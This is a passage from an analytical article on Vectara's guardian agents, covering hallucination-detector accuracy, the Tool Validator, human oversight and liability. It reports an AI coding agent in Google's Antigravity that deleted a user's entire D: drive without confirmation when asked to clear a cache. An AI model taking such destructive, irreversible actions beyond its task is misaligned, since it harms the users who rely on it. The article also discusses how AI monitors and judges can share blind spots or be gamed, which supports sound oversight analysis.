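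Published results are well below that. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested detectors on summaries by ten LLMs in which people had marked the hallucinations. Vectara's commercial HHEM-2.1 had a balanced accuracy of 55.68%, and the best detector, GPT-4-Turbo, reached 57.65%. In the enlarged 2025 version (Bao and colleagues), HHEM-2.1 scored 55.27% and the best method 62.31%. These numbers understate how well detectors do on ordinary text, because the researchers, many of them at Vectara, chose mainly summaries on which popular detectors disagreed. Even the human annotators sometimes agreed no better than chance before they discussed their answers. It is still worrying that, for nine of 13 detectors, more than 70% of the errors were harmful hallucinations passed as consistent.

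Tamber and colleagues tested detectors on three other datasets as well as FaithBench, including all three HCMBench judges:

| Judge | Average over four datasets | FaithBench alone |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open, claim by claim | 67.1% | 66.7% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, claim by claim | 71.2% | 60.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, whole summary | 74.4% | 66.6% |

If HHEM correctly classified 67% of both flawed and sound answers, it would miss about 16 of the 50 flawed answers in the invented example and wrongly flag more than 300 sound ones. The commercial version may do better, and both versions may do better on easier text.

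HCMBench adds outside judges, which is a reasonable but partial answer to the circularity objection, because HHEM still has one of the three votes. If the corrector has learned to produce text that HHEM scores highly, an edited answer fails only when both of the other judges reject it.

A vote also helps less when the judges make the same mistakes. Tamber and colleagues tried a vote of three LLMs using their FaithJudge method, with individual accuracies of 73.2%, 77.5% and 79.5%. If the errors were independent, the vote would have been roughly 86% accurate, but it reached 80.7%, only 1.2 points above the best single judge.

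FaithJudge does much better than the older detectors. With o3-mini-high as the judge, its balanced accuracy on FaithBench is 84.0%, excluding borderline cases. It can catch small shifts in meaning, such as when a Grok-3 summary described a "reportedly carcinogenic" chemical as carcinogenic. However, it relies on marked examples of other responses to the same source as the one being judged. These are available for a fixed benchmark, but a company answering a new question about its own files won't have them.

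### An independent test of repair

The closest independent comparison comes from Leiden University. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) tests a system with a similar structure to Vectara's, though not Vectara's product itself. A detector flagged 916 of 2,700 RAGTruth answers, and a second model, the verifier, checked each claim in those answers against the source. The researchers compared three ways to treat the claims that failed: deleting them, replacing them with source text, and rewriting them. Rewriting is the closest to what Vectara does.

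All three methods reduced the share of answers that LLM judges considered hallucinated. By one judge's count, deletion lowered it by 39 percentage points and rewriting by 28, but deletion kept only 64.3% of the text, while rewriting kept 80.1%. In one example, an answer stated that a woman had been arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison, but the source supported only the sentence length. Deletion removed the whole claim, while rewriting kept the supported part. Mulakkayala and colleagues point out that a system can score arbitrarily well on a hallucination metric by deleting more of each answer.

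The system also changed 83.5% of the 176 flagged answers in which human annotators had found nothing wrong. The verifier caught 86% of the unsupported claims, but only 40% of the claims it flagged were unsupported according to the annotators. Some of the system's edits may have removed errors that the annotators missed, but there is no way to determine how many from the study. Its LLM judges' ratings don't resolve this, since they labeled most of the clean answers as hallucinated before any repair.

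The detector missed 203 answers that contained hallucinations, so even perfect repairs would have left 7.5% of all 2,700 answers flawed. The invented example showed the same problem, but a larger share of errors is left over in this real data.

*FRED* (2025), a study of financial text, found that GPT-4.1 mini was good at correcting errors in the FAVA dataset but barely improved passages that required reasoning about numbers. Vectara names finance as one of the industries that need the corrector, so a bank should test it on its own tables before relying on a score from a general benchmark such as FAVABENCH.

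### When the passages are wrong or incomplete

The corrector is no better than HHEM at detecting wrong passages or omissions, and its edits can introduce errors. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) notes that correction methods that rely on one retrieval channel are sensitive to biased retrieval and incomplete evidence. If the system retrieves last year's personnel policy but the LLM happens to give this year's holiday entitlement, the corrector would probably change the correct number to match the old document.

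The corrector's edits can also create omissions. Suppose a bottling machine's manual gives the repair steps on one page and the warning to cut the power on the page before, and the system retrieves only the page with the steps. An LLM might still include the warning from its general knowledge. The corrector would find no support for the warning in the retrieved page and could delete it. The worker would then get an answer that lacks the warning but has a higher consistency score.

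## Guardian agents, human oversight and liability

Vectara sells the Hallucination Corrector as a "guardian agent", its term for software that monitors another AI system and corrects its outputs or blocks its actions. Suppose the assistant in the bottle factory tells a worker to set a valve to the wrong pressure. A detector such as HHEM gives the answer a low score but doesn't change it. A fixed-rule guardrail blocks the answer only if it breaks a rule that a programmer has written, such as a maximum pressure for that valve. A human reviewer can check the manual, and can call a technician if the manual itself seems wrong. A guardian agent replaces the number with the one in the manual, and the worker may never learn that the answer was changed.

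Eva Nahari, Vectara's chief product officer, told VentureBeat that the corrector counts as an agent because it is "taking an action on behalf of someone". It meets that test when it replaces text that a user would otherwise have read, but so does autocorrect on a phone. AI agents usually plan steps and choose tools, and the corrector does neither. It also fails Nahari's test if a customer displays its edits as suggestions, because the user then takes the action. The word "agent" is mostly marketing here, and a buyer should care more about what the software can change without approval.

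### Where the term came from

The term "guardian agent" appears to come from the research and advisory firm Gartner. In October 2024, about seven months before Vectara released the corrector, Gartner (2024) predicted that 40% of chief information officers would demand "Guardian Agents" by 2028 to track, oversee or contain what AI agents do. The idea is a little older. *GuardianAgentBench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 system called GuardAgent, which monitors another agent by writing code to check it. In *Trusted AI*, Vectara's post announcing the corrector, Nahari wrote about "helper modules" and was unsure whether the category had a name yet, before calling them guardian agents.

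Gartner uses the term "guardian agent" more broadly than Vectara does. Gartner (2025) divides guardian agents into reviewers, which check AI-generated content; monitors, which track agents' actions for a person or another AI to follow up; and protectors, which adjust or block actions as they happen. Gartner would count a monitor that only keeps records as a guardian agent, even though it wouldn't intervene.

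Nahari also explains in her post why she thinks fixed rules are inadequate. She imagines an agent that is told to get rid of termites as cheaply as possible and books a service that burns the house down. The agent has done what its user asked, and hardly anyone would have thought to write a rule against burning the house down. This is a good argument for flexible checks on unforeseen harms, but a much weaker one when anyone could foresee the harm, such as erasing a whole disk.

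### The Tool Validator

Vectara released its second guardian agent, the Tool Validator, on December 11, 2025. The corrector edits what a model has written, while the Tool Validator checks what an agent is about to do. As Vectara's *Introducing a New Guardian Agent* explains, the agent proposes a tool call and the validator runs three checks on it before anything happens:

- whether the call's arguments (the values that the agent sends to the tool) are complete, valid and suited to the context
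- whether the agent has skipped a tool that the task needs
- whether the agent is calling a tool that the task doesn't need

For example, the second check should catch an agent that tries to create a calendar event without looking for conflicts. The validator can let the call through, block it or return an explanation, which the agent uses to revise its plan and try again. Vectara logs each correction.

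In his launch statement (Vectara, 2025), Awadallah blamed agents' disappointing results on missing infrastructure. He said it was "almost impossible" for agents to deliver what they promise without an overarching "operating system" for accuracy, reliability and security. He added that the validator removes major causes of the 95% failure rate that an MIT report gave for companies' AI projects. SiliconANGLE's *Vectara's new Tool Validator promises to prevent AI agent planning errors* (2025) quoted him without the condition about an operating system, which made him sound much more pessimistic about agents than he was.

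Vectara calls its product an agent operating system, so this diagnosis also promoted what it sells. Later results from Vectara's researchers give the diagnosis limited support. Naik and colleagues ran six models on Vectara's platform and on two open-source alternatives, LangChain and LlamaIndex, and each model's average score varied by less than four percentage points between platforms. The comparison didn't include guardian agents, so it doesn't show whether their checks help.

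The release also said that early mistakes compound. In the same tests, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82% on tasks with one round of tool calls and 51% on tasks with seven. This decline is steep, but smaller than it would be if each round had an independent 82% chance of success, which would put the score after seven rounds at about a quarter.

Nahari said at the launch that "tool-call accuracy" in common open-source frameworks ranged from roughly 5% to 59%, but according to Vectara's *Guardian Agents Benchmark*, these figures are the share of 907 scenarios in which an agent got both the tool calls and the final answer right. Some of the choices graded as failures may also have been reasonable. Naik and colleagues excluded tasks with several equally valid solutions from the later version of 580 scenarios because they had been graded inconsistently. Scores on that version, with mostly newer models,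 ranged from 63% to 75%.

### What the checks achieved

Vectara's benchmark post left measuring the effect of guardian agents for later. Naik and colleagues, most of them at Vectara, published results in July 2026. They built the same three checks into LlamaIndex, so they tested the product's method but not the product itself. Without the checks, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 151 of the 580 scenarios. With them, it passed 30 of those 151, but the checks wrongly blocked two of the 429 it had passed before. Its success rate rose from 74% to 79%.

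This is a useful gain with very few false alarms, but four in five failures remained. The checks added between 2.8 and 7.7 points across the six models and beat safety instructions in the prompt every time.

The test has a circularity problem like the one with HHEM and the corrector. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the scenarios, ran the checks and graded the results, so the checks may have steered agents towards behaviour that Sonnet grades highly. People agreed with Sonnet's grades in 56 of 60 sampled cases, which is reassuring but doesn't rule this out.

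When an agent still hadn't fixed a call after two retries, the system blocked it and alerted a person, who received the full history. Naik and colleagues don't report how many of the 121 remaining failures ended this way. The number matters because an agent that stops and asks for help leaves its task unfinished but avoids a mistake such as paying the wrong supplier.

### Would it have saved the drive?

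Vectara made a bolder claim about a recent accident. Tassos M, a photographer and graphic designer in Greece, was using Google's Antigravity, a programming tool built around AI agents, to make an app for sorting photos. The app's server needed a restart, and he asked the agent to clear the cache first. On November 27, 2025, the agent ran `rmdir /s /q d:\`, according to the AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D: Drive* (2026). On Windows, this command deletes everything on the D drive without asking for confirmation. He couldn't recover the files, though he had copies of most of them elsewhere.

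SiliconANGLE reported Vectara's claim that the Tool Validator would have stopped this, because it prevents agents from using tools such as file systems when they don't need them. But the agent did need the file system, since clearing a cache means deleting files. The mistake was giving the command the path `d:\` instead of the cache folder's path, which a check for unnecessary tools wouldn't be expected to catch.

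The article cites an incident overview on GitHub that attributed the accident to an incorrect tool. This may be *Awesome AI Agent Failures*, a list that Vectara hosts there. The accident fits the list's broad category of "incorrect tool use", which includes invalid arguments, but the list's entry on Antigravity gives a different cause, a "Turbo mode" that let the agent run commands without confirmation.

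The validator's argument check had a better chance. Vectara's example is checking whether a user ID is present, and `d:\` would pass a test like that because it is a valid address. But the check also receives the agent's full context, so a capable model might notice that nobody had asked to delete a drive. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026) describes another toolkit, in which model judges test whether the values in a tool call are grounded. That is the right kind of check for this accident, but Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* found that customizable judge models still had trouble detecting faulty tool calls.

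Naik and colleagues tested six domains, none of which involves file systems. So Vectara's claim could be true, but its published results don't support it, and the reason Vectara gave is wrong. The validator also works inside the agent's execution loop, so Google would probably have had to build it into Antigravity.

A rule against deleting the root of a drive would have stopped this command, though Nahari dismisses fixed rules as "fragile". A request for confirmation might have stopped it too. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) recommended running such tools in a locked-down environment, which would have limited the damage whatever the agent did.

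### How much checking Awadallah leaves to people

Awadallah wants people to be able to trace each sentence of an answer to its source, and the system to refer them to an expert when an answer is uncertain, as the bottle factory's assistant does. On The Stack Overflow Podcast, he gave a similar example, SonoSim, which uses Vectara's software to help radiologists set up ultrasound machines. He compares using such assistants to the scene in *The Matrix* where the hero learns kung fu by plugging into a computer.

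Giving expert work to people who aren't experts makes human checking harder. A technician may recognise a bad repair instruction, but the factory worker uses the assistant because he or she lacks that knowledge. A link to page 212 of the manual helps only a worker who can understand that page. When the interviewer worried about people who know kung fu without understanding it, Awadallah agreed that this was a concern and proposed teaching the fundamentals first, as schools teach arithmetic before they allow calculators. That seems right for software engineers, but the factory bought the assistant so that its workers wouldn't need a technician's training.

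He also expects people to trust AI without attribution eventually, and called this "a matter of when, not if". He reasons that people will correct the source documents as they use these systems, gradually cleaning the data. Yet he told AI Time Journal, in *Amr Awadallah, Founder & CEO at Vectara*, that AI will always need a separate system to check the facts. He seems to expect people to stop checking sources while software keeps checking facts. But a company's data doesn't stay clean, because policies change and factories buy new machines. Links to sources also take little effort to maintain, so they are worth having even if only one reader in a hundred follows them.

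Vectara's messages about human oversight are mixed. Its *Guardian Agents for Trusted and Scalable AI* advertises "set and forget" guardrails, but the uses it lists include flagging high-risk maintenance actions for human review. Vectara's *2026* predicted that businesses would keep people in the loop until they fully trusted their agents.

### From silent edits to suggestions

How much a person can check also depends on how a customer displays the corrector's work. Vectara offered five options at the launch in May 2025. Four of them run from silent correction to optional suggestion:

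| Option | What the user sees | What the user can check |
|---|---|---|
| Seamless correction | Only the corrected text | The final text against any linked sources, but not whether the software changed it |
| Highlighted changes | The corrected text with edits marked, and explanations on demand | Where the edits are and why the software made them |
| Full transparency | The suggested fix beside a full explanation | The reasoning behind each edit |
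| Correction suggestions | The original text with possible problems flagged, and an optional fix | Both versions, before choosing one |

Vectara suggests full transparency for testing and expert analysis rather than for ordinary users. The fifth option, "formulation refinement", rewrites answers that are misleading without containing hallucinations, to lower their "uncertainty score". Users could check these edits only if the customer displayed them through one of the other options. A lower score also doesn't guarantee that the new wording is less misleading.

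The practical case for automatic correction is strong. If an assistant gives 10,000 answers a day and a person needs three minutes to check each one, checking them all takes 500 hours a day. If software flags 5% of them for review, the work falls to 25 hours. Gartner's *Meet Your Guardian Agent Overseeing AI* argues that there will soon be too much AI for people to oversee unaided. Aaraj (2026), in *Technology Innovation Institute: AI agents need proof, not promises*, similarly argues that a company that has a person approve every action an agent takes loses the productivity it wanted from agents. People also miss plausible errors, especially after reading hundreds of correct answers in a row.

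When edits are silent, users can't tell how often the system fails, and workers who see only clean answers have no reason to be careful with the next one. Silent edits also undermine Awadallah's plan for cleaning up data, which depends on people noticing mistakes in the sources. For example, if the corrector changes a correct holiday entitlement to match last year's policy, someone in the personnel department who sees the edit may spot the conflict and remove the old document. Otherwise, the document stays there and makes the next answer wrong too. OODA Loop's *Beyond Human Limits*, a summary of Awadallah's 2024 talk, likens the fact-checking layer to a second opinion, but patients who get a second opinion usually hear both, whereas silent edits hide the first answer.

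Logs solve part of this, because a company can keep a record of edits that it doesn't show to users. Vectara wrote in its announcement of the Tool Validator that safety "you cannot see is useless" for debugging and compliance. However, the log leaves out errors that the software missed, so the company would also have to check a sample of the answers that passed. With both the log and these checks, silent correction seems acceptable for a question about office parking. For a machine repair or a drug dose, the user should see the edit or be referred to an expert.

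### Who answers for a mistake

Awadallah has said little about who should be responsible when an agent makes a mistake. His interviews with The Stack Overflow Podcast and AI Time Journal cover accuracy, sources and privacy but not liability, and his statements for the two guardian agent launches don't address it either. The 2024 promise that businesses needn't worry about liability for hallucinated answers came from Vectara as a company.

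In the best-known ruling on the subject, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered Air Canada in February 2024 to pay Jake Moffatt about $812. Moffatt had needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto in 2022 for his grandmother's funeral. Royle (2024) recounts in *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says* that the airline's chatbot told him he could buy full-price tickets and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. He paid about $590 to get there and $630 to return, but the airline refused the refund because the chatbot had been wrong.

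Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a page or a chatbot. Although the chatbot's answer included a link to the page with the correct policy, the tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have checked one part of the site against another. A link to the source may help a careful reader, but in this case it didn't make Moffatt responsible for the airline's error.

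By the same reasoning, a guardian agent wouldn't shift responsibility away from the company that deploys it. A customer deals with the airline, regardless of whether the error came from the model that wrote the answer or the one that corrected it. A guardian agent might still help the company's defence. The tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and a company that had tested and installed a good guardian agent could argue that it had. Royle covered a panel where Raza Habib, the head of an AI startup, said the airline should have had better guardrails. Habib assumed that the chatbot resembled ChatGPT, but Air Canada told Royle that the chatbot predated generative AI.

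The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it concerns a false statement rather than something an agent did. Responsibility for an agent's actions may be harder to divide. Tassos accepted some of the blame for his lost files because he had used Turbo mode, but he also blamed Google for building a tool with no guardrails against obviously dangerous commands. Windows Central's *This is a critical failure on my part* reported his complaint that the set-up process hadn't suggested safeguards such as backups or a restricted environment. Google said only that it was investigating. A business that buys a guardian agent could try to recover its losses from the vendor, but that would depend on their contract and wouldn't remove the business's obligations to its own customers.

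The logs could become important evidence in such disputes. Aaraj warns that ordinary logs are often incomplete or impossible to verify, and recommends tamper-resistant records that outsiders can check. Good records can protect the company that keeps them, but they could also help an injured customer prove negligence if they show that the company had set a low threshold for accepting answers or had ignored weeks of warnings.
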